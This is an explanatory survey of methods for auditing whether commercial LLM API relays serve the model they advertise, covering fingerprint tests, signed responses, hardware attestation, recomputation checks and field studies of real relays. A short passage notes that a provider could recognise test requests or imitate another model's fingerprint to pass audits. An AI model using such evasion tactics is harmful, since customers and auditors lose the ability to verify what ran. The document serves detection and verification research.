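Pasquini and colleagues instead wanted to identify the model inside an application, such as a website's chatbot. The tester doesn't know the application's system prompt or settings, so the team looked for questions that different model versions answer differently but that any one version answers similarly whatever its prompt and settings.

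Their program, LLMmap, sends as few as eight such questions. A trained neural network converts the answers into a list of numbers, and the program finds the known model with the most similar list. It identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. As an audit, however, it has no built-in limit on false alarms, because it reports the nearest match in its library without calculating how often a genuine model would be matched to the wrong entry.

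Bruckner's method needs even less text. It relies on the fact that models are bad at choosing at random and each has its own biases. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner collected one-word answers from 165 models on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, using ten tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, each in four languages.

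To compare two models on one task, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. Averaged over the tasks, the median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

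The audit accepts a claimed identity if the distance is below a threshold. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. They rose to 10.6% when the audit used only eight of the forty combinations of task and language, which took about 120 requests. Collecting the full set of answers cost $0.21 per model on average.

An error rate of 7.3% is impressive for a test based on one-word answers, but it is too high to justify accusing a relay of substitution. If one relay in ten substitutes the model, 41% of the test's flags would be wrong. The test also needs an immediate answer, so it doesn't work on models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, including OpenAI's o-series and some flagship chat endpoints.

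### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

The methods above mostly examine how a model words or randomises its answers, which a change of temperature or system prompt can easily alter. *KBF* (Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares facts instead.

Easy questions are no use for detecting a substituted model, because most models know the answers. In a test with four models, the others matched the reference model's answers to 78% to 96% of common questions. Very obscure questions also fail, because the reference guesses, and it repeated its own earlier answer only 39% to 45% of the time. Questions at the boundary of the reference's knowledge work better. On these, it agreed with itself 84% to 93% of the time, while the others agreed with it 44% to 79% of the time.

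An example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a chemical reagent, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126 °C. A wrong stored answer is just as useful if the reference model repeats it, and perhaps more useful, since another model is less likely to arrive at it independently.

The auditor first builds a set of questions. The reference model proposes obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming, and software turns each fact into a sentence with a blank. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then answers the questions, and the auditor normally drops those on which it agrees with the reference model. The reference model answers the remaining questions again, including at a higher temperature, and the auditor keeps only those with consistent answers. Each field has its own tolerance. Boiling points may differ by 3 °C and drug half-lives by 10%, but chromosome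 counts must match exactly.

The auditor then calibrates the test by putting all the questions to the reference again and counting how often it contradicts its stored answers. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its stored answers on 4.3% of 681 questions. Because this rate could be low by chance, KBF uses a cautious upper bound, p₀. If the true rate were p₀, the reference would have only a 1% chance of contradicting itself so rarely.

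Finally, the auditor sends the questions to the relay and counts the mismatches, *k*, among the *n* usable answers. The binomial formula gives the chance of at least that many mismatches if the true rate were p₀:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × p₀^j × (1 − p₀)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of *n*. If the chance is below 5%, KBF reports that the service differs from the reference.

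With 100 questions and a bound of 15%, an endpoint right at the bound would produce 15 mismatches on average. It would produce 30 or more in only about one in 10,000 audits, so an auditor who finds 30 rejects the claim that the endpoint is the reference. It would produce 20 or more in 10.7% of audits, so 20 mismatches are too few to reject the claim, and the threshold is 22. The formula treats the questions as independent, which is an approximation because one request can contain up to ten of them.

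A result of 20 does not show that the relay is honest. GPT-4.1-nano, a budget model with 109 questions and a bound of 15.3%, is close to this example. When Fang and colleagues put its questions to flagship models, the mismatch rates were only 17% to 21%, because strong models can answer most of the questions a weak one can. The test missed ten swaps in which a stronger model replaced GPT-4.1-nano. When GPT-4.1-nano was given the flagships' questions, it failed 72% to 79% of them.

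The main evaluation covers only swaps to a cheaper model or one in the same price class, since a relay has little reason to deliver a more expensive model than it sold. KBF detected all 155 such swaps among 16 models. Twelve of these were between models in the same family, a kind of swap that Model Equality Testing had difficulty detecting. When 15 of the models were told in the system prompt that they were Claude Opus 4.6, their factual answers remained consistent with their own baselines.

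None of the 16 honest controls produced a false alarm. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a test with a rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of passing all 16. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues added 28 more controls, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, again without a false alarm. If all 44 controls are independent, a test with a false-alarm rate of 6.6% would have a 5% chance of passing them all. For the newest models, they reported only the results of these honest controls, not detection rates.

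The references came from OpenRouter, which is itself a relay, although the researchers fixed which company served each model and disabled automatic switching. The questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse them until the reference changes. Each audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the study, then costs about $0.67.

### What KBF found at real relays

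Fang and colleagues also audited relay platforms that were open to customers. In the detailed results for six platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models and one as GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Across all eleven platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged none advertised as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

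At a 5% threshold, chance should produce at most one or two flags in 28 tests, so it is a poor explanation for the seven observed. But the evidence is stronger for some endpoints than for others. On one platform, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted the reference on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the reference itself. Two other flagged Opus endpoints had mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the cut-off.

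Prices provide some of the best circumstantial evidence. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a cheap tier and a more expensive one. KBF flagged the cheap tier on five of them and the expensive tier on one. If a platform's ordinary software had caused the mismatches, one would expect them in both tiers. But cheap tiers may differ in other ways, and nobody had the equivalent of B-Root's log to check which model had answered. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a flag as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of which model ran.

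### Estimating the share of swapped requests

To detect partial substitution, Fang and colleagues assume that the relay sends each request, containing up to ten questions, entirely to one model or the other. They score a request +1 if the relay's mismatch rate is higher than the reference's on the same questions, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal. The auditor goes through all the questions twice and adds up the scores. For an honest relay, the total should be near zero.

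In simulations that replayed stored answers, this method detected 95% of relays that sent 15% of their requests to a substitute, but only for the easiest of eight pairs of models. The share needed for 95% detection ranged from 15% to 34% for the four budget substitutes and from 22% to 55% for substitutes in the same class as the original, so a relay that swaps one request in ten would often go undetected.

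An auditor can also use the increase in mismatches to estimate the share of requests the relay is swapping. If the mismatch rate is 6 percentage points above the reference's, and full substitution would raise it by 40 points, then the relay is swapping about 15% of requests. The 40-point figure depends on the substitute model, so an auditor who doesn't know which model that is will get a different estimate for each candidate.

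The IRIS gateway audit, the method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin, makes a similar estimate from random strings. The auditor asks the advertised model and some possible substitutes for eight random digits, say, or sixteen coin flips. A classifier learns from features such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs are. It can then calculate how likely it is that a new string came from the advertised model. A string that looks sufficiently untypical counts as a tell. The genuine model produces some tells too, at a rate *a*, while the substitute produces them at a higher rate, *q*. If the relay swaps a share *s* of requests, the overall rate of tells is

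f = (1 − s) × a + s × q

and therefore

s = (f − a) / (q − a)

Suppose 5% of the genuine model's strings and 65% of the substitute's are tells. If 23 of 100 strings from the relay are tells, the estimated share of strings from the substitute is (23 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 30%. If the auditor doesn't know which model the substitute is, the most cautious assumption is that all of its strings are tells. Its share must then be at least (23 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 19%, apart from sampling error.

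The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how often the genuine model produces tells. If it almost never does, a few tells are enough, and halving the share of requests sent to the substitute roughly doubles the number needed. If it produces them regularly, the auditor has to detect a small rise in a noisy rate, and halving that share roughly quadruples the number.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin built mixtures from real answers by 17 models and tested each with 80 requests. The average detection rate was 85% when the substitute handled 30% of requests, 67% at 20% and 30% at 10%. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%, and the estimated shares were typically within about four percentage points of the truth. Removing the substitute from the library lowered the detection rate at a 30% share only from 85% to 78%.

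These figures cover the 218 of 272 pairs of models different enough to pass a preliminary check. Many of the other 54 were close relatives, such as models of different sizes within the Qwen3 family, which a dishonest relay could plausibly swap for one another. In a separate experiment, the audit set its own number of requests, aiming for 90% power. Power averaged 73% and reached the target for only 17.8% of the usable pairs. The researchers attribute this shortfall to having only about 33 calibration answers per pair.

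### What each method needs and what a positive result means

| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost or effort | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Sample answers from a trusted reference | Under $1 per test | The answers differ from the reference's, for any reason |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | 100 API requests and 10,000 local answers | The answers differ from the local copy's, for any reason |
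| LLMmap | A library of known models | As few as 8 requests | Another model in the library is the closest match |
| Single-token answers | A reference, and a model that can answer without reasoning | $0.21 per model for the full set | The one-word answers differ more than the threshold allows |
| KBF | The official endpoint or a trusted route to it | Up to about $0.67 per audit, plus preparation | The service contradicts the reference on obscure facts too often |
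| IRIS gateway audit | A reference, plus possible substitutes to name one | 80 requests in the main test, plus preparation | Too many random strings are untypical of the advertised model |

Fang and colleagues compared four of these methods under conditions that an honest relay might create. They varied the temperature, added system prompts such as one for customer support, and in some trials inserted retrieved documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials and caught all 60 substitutions. Model Equality Testing also caught all 60, but flagged 29 of the 30 honest trials. The IRIS gateway audit flagged 6 honest trials and caught 48 substitutions, and LLMmap flagged 19 and caught 46.

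The paper that introduced KBF also ran this comparison and had to adapt the other methods to it, so KBF's lead may not hold up elsewhere. Model Equality Testing assumes the same settings on both sides, and most of these trials deliberately broke that assumption. Its result is still relevant to customers because they can request a temperature but can't check that the relay used it.

The methods also differ in whether they flag changes in how the same model is run. When one open model ran at several providers, the IRIS gateway audit could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to quantization and to differences in the software that runs the model. Bruckner compared 34 such pairs, and ten were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. KBF flagged none of nine quantized services. Ignoring quantization is an advantage for a customer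 who only wants to know whether Claude has been replaced with another model, but it misses a problem for one who wants exactly the published weights.

Running two kinds of test can therefore narrow down the cause. If an endpoint fails Model Equality Testing but passes KBF, altered settings or quantization are more likely than a different model. Failing both makes substitution more plausible. Passing both does not rule it out. In their study of unofficial relays, Zhang and colleagues warn that Model Equality Testing covers only the sampled answers and cannot certify the service.

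## The view that only signed or attested computation can show which model ran

A fingerprint test compares samples of answers, so at best it gives a probability about a service as a whole. It cannot show which model wrote a particular answer. Some researchers therefore want evidence that comes with each answer, such as a signature from the company that ran the model, or attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the code running on it. They also point to realistic cases in which outside tests have failed.

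### Where outside tests failed

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many of these cases. A provider might serve a smaller model than it advertises, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. It might use the substitute for only some requests, or withhold data that an auditor needs. The paper tries existing tests mainly on a hard-to-detect substitute, an 8-bit copy of the advertised model.

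Text classifiers did no better than chance at telling an original model from its 8-bit copy. The team trained them on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, and their accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series.

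Benchmark scores were no more useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%.

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, had less than 20% power for smaller models even when every answer came from the quantized copy. It did better on larger models until the team mixed in genuine answers. When one answer in five came from the copy, the test's power was about 5%, no higher than the false-alarm rate the team had allowed.

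These results are strong evidence against using such tests to detect quantization, but weaker evidence against using them to detect swaps to a different, cheaper model, since KBF later detected those swaps reliably. The result for mixed answers applies more widely, because partial substitution also makes KBF less effective.

### Why the same model produces different numbers

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. An auditor with a copy of the model could compare these directly with the copy's values, which should reveal much more than the text does. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, but the values do not match exactly even when the model is the same.

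The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU performs billions of additions per token, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other customers' requests in the same batch.

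The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its likeliest token, and produced 80 different texts. Cai and colleagues compared several API services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, again always choosing the likeliest token, and none of the outputs matched exactly.

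An auditor therefore has to allow some difference in log probabilities, and if the allowance is wide, the audit may miss a lightly quantized model. The provider also has to supply the log probabilities. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. Even when a provider does supply them, an outside auditor has no copy of a proprietary model to compare them with.

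A provider may also recognise test requests and treat them differently, or imitate another model's fingerprint. Supporters of outside testing reply that auditors can renew their probes, as KBF allows, and make them resemble ordinary use, as Zhu and colleagues did. These measures make cheating harder, but when a relay passes, the auditor still cannot be sure whether it is honest or recognised the test.

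### How DNSSEC makes the messenger unimportant

DNSSEC lets software check that DNS records are genuine without having to catch impostors. The owner of a domain creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The owner signs the domain's records with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. For a .com domain, the .com servers show that the public key is genuine by publishing a signed hash of it, a short code computed from the key that changes if the key changes. The DNS root publishes a signed hash of .com's key in the same way, and software that checks signatures comes with the root's key installed.

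A client that receives an address for a signed domain can follow this chain and detect any alteration, no matter who delivered the reply. If Liu and colleagues had signed their domains with DNSSEC, the intercepted replies that still gave the correct address could have passed the check. That would have been the right result, because the client received the address it requested.

A domain's owner can sign its address once for everybody, because the address exists before anyone asks for it. A model writes a new answer to each request, so each answer has to be signed as it is produced. Model answers also have no single correct text to check against, as a DNS lookup has a correct address, so a signature can only establish where the text came from.

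### What a signature on an answer would have to bind

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes such a signature for existing model APIs. The client asks for it in the request. The provider hashes the request and the complete response separately, signs the pair of hashes and attaches the signature to the response. The client recomputes both hashes from what it sent and received, and checks the signature with the provider's published key.

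A signature on the answer alone would be of little use, because a relay could attach a genuine signed answer to the wrong question. The signature also has to cover the request, including the system prompt and settings such as the temperature and length limit. It has to cover the earlier conversation too, or a relay could silently shorten the conversation and return a valid answer to what was left. In the strictest mode of AEX, the client's hash covers the whole request, including the settings and model name that the client sent. A random number chosen by the client helps the client detect an old answer that has been resent.

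The model version is harder to verify, because a name such as "Claude" can refer to different weights in different months. A provider can sign an exact version name, but the signature shows only that the provider claims to have run that version. Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt added by the provider.

For a streamed answer, AEX links the pieces in a chain:

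chain(i) = H(chain(i − 1), H(piece i))

H is the hash function, and the chain starts from the hash of the request. If anyone removes, adds or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one. Honest relays also make changes, for instance when they convert between API formats, so AEX lets a relay the customer trusts add its own signed receipt for each change. Checking took 0.5 to 1.5 ms in Guan's prototype, though the test used a simulated provider on a single machine.

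Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This is a good objection when the customer suspects the provider, but a relay's customer usually suspects the relay. If OpenAI signed its answers, a relay that used another model would have no valid signature to pass on, because it cannot forge OpenAI's. For this purpose, a signature from the official endpoint would do most of what DNSSEC does, without special hardware.

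### How hardware attests to a model

Attestation is meant for customers who do not want to take the provider's word either. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the program inside. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model API this way:

1. The provider starts its software in an isolated virtual machine. The processor computes a measurement, a hash of the software that it loads.
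2. The GPU joins over an encrypted link. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), it creates a signing key when it starts and certifies it with a key embedded in the device, so that a client can confirm that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in its protected mode.
3. The program inside computes the hash of the model's weights and checks that it belongs to the advertised name.
4. The program creates its own pair of keys, and the hardware includes the public one in a signed report.
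5. The client checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. Only then does it open an encrypted connection using the program's key, so nobody outside can answer in the program's place.

The provider has to publish the program so that others can work out the expected measurement, but it can keep the weights secret. If the model is open, anyone can compute the correct hash of its weights. With a proprietary model, the hash shows only that the same weights ran each time, and the customer relies on the developer to say which model has that hash.

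Protecting the computation slows it only a little. When Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, protection lowered total output by 2.9% and raised the time to first token from 68 to 79 ms. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of about 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups. Most of the avoidable slowdown arises because the computer encrypts every command to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a simplified test, a step with 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long with confidential computing turned on, but only 4% longer once the software bundled the commands. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai,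 which has an interest in low figures. They also did not measure the time needed for attestation or test whether the protection holds.

As Song points out, attestation moves customers' trust from the provider to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and NVIDIA's version does not cover models that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers have also broken some trusted execution environments by observing side effects such as timing.

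### Attesting the relay instead of the model

A relay cannot make a model provider adopt any of this, but it can attest to its own behaviour. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a relay that handles customers' requests only inside a trusted execution environment. Accounts, billing and scheduling stay on the operator's ordinary machine.

Before using AEGIS, the customer or a coding agent reads the 851 lines of protected code, rebuilds the program and records its measurement. A small program on the customer's computer then sends nothing until it has verified the relay's attestation. The encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment, which forwards the request unchanged to an address on a fixed list. The operator can choose which account pays but cannot read the request or add an address to the list.

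The operator cannot change the model name either, because it is part of the request. In one test, the researchers changed the model in the operator's own records, and the request still went out unaltered. In DNS terms, the operator can no longer run a proxy that answers from its own server.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 ms to small requests, including 3.7 ms for forwarding that an ordinary relay would also do. A one-megabyte request takes 52 ms longer. The model provider doesn't have to do anything, and all 100 requests sent to each of three services succeeded.

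One of those services was the relay OpenRouter. The attestation covers only the hop through AEGIS, so it cannot show what OpenRouter did next. Xie and colleagues also assume that the final provider is honest.

The guarantee depends on a careful review of the code. The researchers planted ten flaws and asked two coding agents to find them. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, while OpenAI's Codex missed two, one of which let the operator control the model name in the request.

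An operator who makes money from substitution has no reason to install AEGIS. It is more useful to an honest operator, who can use it to offer customers something a dishonest competitor can't.

### Recomputing the answer

If a model's weights are public, a customer can rerun part of the work. Rounding is one obstacle and the random choice of tokens is another. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the second. Software takes its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Many systems use it to draw a number g(i) for each possible token *i* and then choose the token with the highest total:

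z(i) + T × g(i)

Here *z* is the model's score and *T* the temperature, as before. This produces each token with the usual probability, but anyone with the seed can repeat the draw.

In the Token-DiFR method, the verifier feeds the question and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer. At temperature 1, each possible token's total is its score from the model plus a random number produced from the seed. At each position, the verifier finds the token with the highest total and calculates how far the provider's token falls short of it. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the seed gives 0.3 and 1.25. The totals are 2.3 and 2.25, so the verifier chooses the first token. If the provider returned the second, the shortfall is only 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the seed had given −0.5 for the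 second token, the shortfall would be 1.8, which rounding rarely causes. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values and averages over many tokens.

An honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's more than 98% of the time. With samples of 300 tokens, a 4-bit copy scored worse than an honest service in over 99.9% of comparisons. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest services used different kinds of GPU.

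The provider doesn't have to send extra data, but it has to let the customer set the seed and disclose how its software uses it. At a temperature of zero, nothing is chosen at random, so the customer needs no seed. In November 2025, the team ran the check at temperature zero on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow fitted what they advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra had used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. So even a test this precise could not distinguish a worse model from a different set-up unless someone inspected the output. Passing it also proves nothing about requests at other temperatures.

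*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test based on hidden states, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. A platform that connects customers with providers trains a small network to solve a puzzle using the advertised model's hidden states. The puzzle depends on the customer's prompt and on a secret that only the customer and the platform know. The provider runs the model, passes its hidden states through part of this network and returns the result, about 4 kilobytes of numbers, with the answer. The customer uses the secret to check whether the numbers solve the puzzle.

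The check wrongly rejected an honest provider for 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts, depending on the model, and accepted a substitute for less than 3%. Combining 30 prompts would bring both error rates below one in 100,000 if the errors are independent. The check adds less than a hundredth of a second per prompt. But every substitute in the main experiment had at most 7 billion parameters, while the advertised models had 13 to 70 billion, so the results are weak evidence about quantized copies or close relatives. The platform must replace each secret after a few hundred prompts.

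Karvonen and colleagues have a similar check that detects a 4-bit copy from two tokens. They warn that hidden states can show that the genuine model processed a text, but not that the model generated it.

None of these checks helps a customer who wants to verify Claude or GPT, because they all require public weights. A zero-knowledge proof could, since it lets a provider prove facts about a computation without revealing the weights, but generating one is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Song reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation, but a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model still took 450 seconds on a GPU. With Song's default settings, a response can pass even if almost half of its tokens are not genuine, and lowering that limit to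 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

### What customers can get in 2026

Companies already sell attested access to some models. Xie and colleagues list Tinfoil and Privatemode, whose customers can check the serving software before sending a prompt but can choose only from the models those services host. Other companies, including RedPill and Phala, offer attested gateways.

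Attested services could also help outside testers, much as B-Root's log helped Wei and Heidemann. An auditor could run a fingerprint test on a service after attestation had confirmed its model, and count the false alarms.

Unofficial relays, however, mostly sell proprietary models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Gemini API nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers verify that a model ran in protected hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not document any such service. The paper describes the hardware as ready and estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. Signed answers are at an earlier stage, and AEX exists only as a prototype. Guan notes that Zhang and colleagues ended their study of unofficial relays by calling for official endpoints where researchers could confirm a model's identity.

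OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to sign their models' responses, since a relay that sells a weak model under their name damages their reputation. But a signature would also let unofficial resellers prove that their access is genuine, including those who sell where Anthropic forbids it. The companies may prefer to close those resellers' accounts.

DNSSEC is a discouraging precedent. The DNS root has been signed since July 2010, yet most .com domains are still unsigned. Many resolvers do not check the signatures that exist, and most users' devices leave the check to their resolver, so signatures do not protect the path between the device and the resolver, where Liu and colleagues found interception.

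The servers for .com publish a signed statement of whether a domain uses DNSSEC, so a client that checks will notice if someone has stripped the signatures. A relay's customer has no equivalent statement about whether a model API signs its answers. AEX lets the client reject any unsigned answer, but that works only once the official endpoint signs its answers. Until then, even an honest relay has no signature to pass on, so a missing signature is no reason for suspicion.

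## The view that audits should report what a relay delivers and not name its model

As long as official endpoints don't sign their answers, a relay's customers can examine only what reaches them, mainly the text, the token counts and the bill. Several teams that tested commercial relays in 2025 and 2026 think an audit should report only on those things. If a relay's answers are worse than the official ones, the customer knows the service falls short, but not which model ran or what the operator intended. Wu and colleagues write that their findings "do not identify a backend or accuse a provider of malicious conduct".

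### Why a difference does not identify a model

The main argument for this view is that many causes produce the same symptom, which even people who build substitution tests accept. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tells 16 models apart by asking them to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. The paper states that the test cannot distinguish a swapped model from the advertised model running with a search tool, a hidden prompt or some other addition. When the researchers changed the settings but kept the model, the test still flagged some of the services.

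A pilot by Wu and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. They told Claude Opus 5 on the official API to decline questions it couldn't answer, and it got 6 of 40 right. After they removed that instruction, it got 20 right. They did not isolate the instruction's effect, but a relay that silently added a similar one might well look as though it had replaced Opus with a much weaker model.

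Audits based on this view check several parts of the service separately and compare each with something the customer can see. The official API provides a baseline for accuracy and token use, the customer's own request shows what the model was allowed to do, and the price list shows what the request should cost. A customer can act on a shortfall in any of these without knowing its cause. A researcher needs to know whether results published under a model's name would be the same on the official endpoint, and a direct comparison shows that too.

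### Relays behind published research

Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial relays in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Fifteen of the relays were run by individuals with no verifiable identity, and four relays had closed before the team wrote up its results. Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three relays, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and compared these 24 endpoints with the official APIs.

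The largest gap was in medicine. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three relays. On a legal test, its scores through the relays were 40 to 43 percentage points lower than through the official endpoint. Other results were much closer. At one relay, accuracy in mathematics and science was 2.64 points lower on average.

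The team also ran LLMmap, which matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose medical scores collapsed, passed the identity check at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the real model but cut its reasoning to save money. The three scores were almost the same, so a shared cause is likely, but that cause could also be a common supplier or a test setting that none of the relays passed on. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have trusted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong.

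The GPT-5 results show the opposite problem. At two relays, LLMmap's closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but those relays scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model of that size could hardly have done so well, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large, solved 3.33% of the same problems. An altered GPT-5, or a strong model missing from LLMmap's library, fits the evidence better, unless the relays sent LLMmap's queries and the AIME problems to different models.

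Some of the other matches make little commercial sense. One relay's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, although the supposed substitute is more expensive in both cases. The 45.83% is therefore a sound measure of how many endpoints failed the check but a doubtful estimate of how many served another model, and the names of the supposed substitutes are even less reliable.

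### A controlled test of the identity checks

Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable these methods were on six endpoints they set up themselves. Three served GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner, as advertised. The other three advertised the same models but served GLM-4-9B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. The team sent each endpoint 100 queries for LLMmap, issued a separate set of 600 requests for Model Equality Testing, and counted how often each method was correct.

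| Method | Correct decisions | False-alarm rate | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 96.00% | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 88.33% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

If LLMmap's 3% false-alarm rate also held on the open market, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by chance, so chance cannot explain 11 failures. But the honest endpoints in this experiment had no hidden prompts or altered settings. When Fang and colleagues added such changes in their comparison of methods, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 honest trials. The team also based the experiment's three swaps on LLMmap's results at the real relays. The experiment therefore shows that LLMmap can recognise GLM-4-9B, but not how often it misidentifies other models as GLM-4-9B.

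Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint is sold under one model's name but its fingerprint matches another's. They say the term describes the mismatch and does not establish the operator's intent, but most readers will still take "deceptive" as an accusation. Wu and colleagues use a clumsier but safer term, "behavioral inconsistency".

The study is still useful to researchers. In one test of how models respond to harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the relays. A safety paper based on one of these relays would have made Gemini look safer than it was, whichever model had answered. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to use a relay publish its address, the advertised model version, the dates and the price tier, and keep the raw responses. When they contacted researchers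 whose papers were affected, they described their messages as alerts about where the data came from and did not allege misconduct.

### Answers, memory and bills at ten gateways

Lin and colleagues presented GateScope, a set of tests for commercial gateways, at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference in October 2026. They applied it to ten gateways and reported only gaps that a customer could observe. The tests cover answers, memory, billing and response times.

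The answer test has 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. The model must list its reasoning steps and then give a final answer in a fixed format. Software records features such as whether the answer is correct, the number of steps and its length. A separate classifier for each of 24 models then decides whether the response looks like that model's output.

The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.968 on answers from the official APIs. A score near 1 means that a classifier recognises nearly all of a model's answers and rarely attributes another model's answers to it. Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on five models outside the 24, and none was mistaken for a known model.

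For the memory test, the team held a 25-turn conversation with each model. They told the model it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was Lego, and then talked about plastics. At turn 10 they asked about its profession, and at turn 11 they changed the favourite toy to Transformers. After a long digression on electric vehicles, they asked about both facts in the last two turns. Five conversations with three checks each gave a maximum score of 15.

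The billing test multiplies the number of tokens a gateway reports by its published prices and compares the result with what the gateway charged.

| Measurement | Official API | Best gateway | Worst gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers recognised as GPT-5 | 97.09% | 97.09% | 13.09% |
| GPT-4o answers recognised as GPT-4o | 98.18% | 95.27% | 46.91% |
| GPT-4o memory checks passed, out of 15 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
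| Charge for GPT-4o above the published price | 0% | 0% | 62.8% |

A different gateway did worst in each kind of test. The gateway with the worst answers passed 13 of the 15 memory checks for GPT-4o and charged the correct amount. The one that overcharged by 62.8% had 92% of its GPT-5 answers recognised as GPT-5. An audit that reported only the model's identity would have cleared the overcharging gateway, or at least missed the customer's main complaint.

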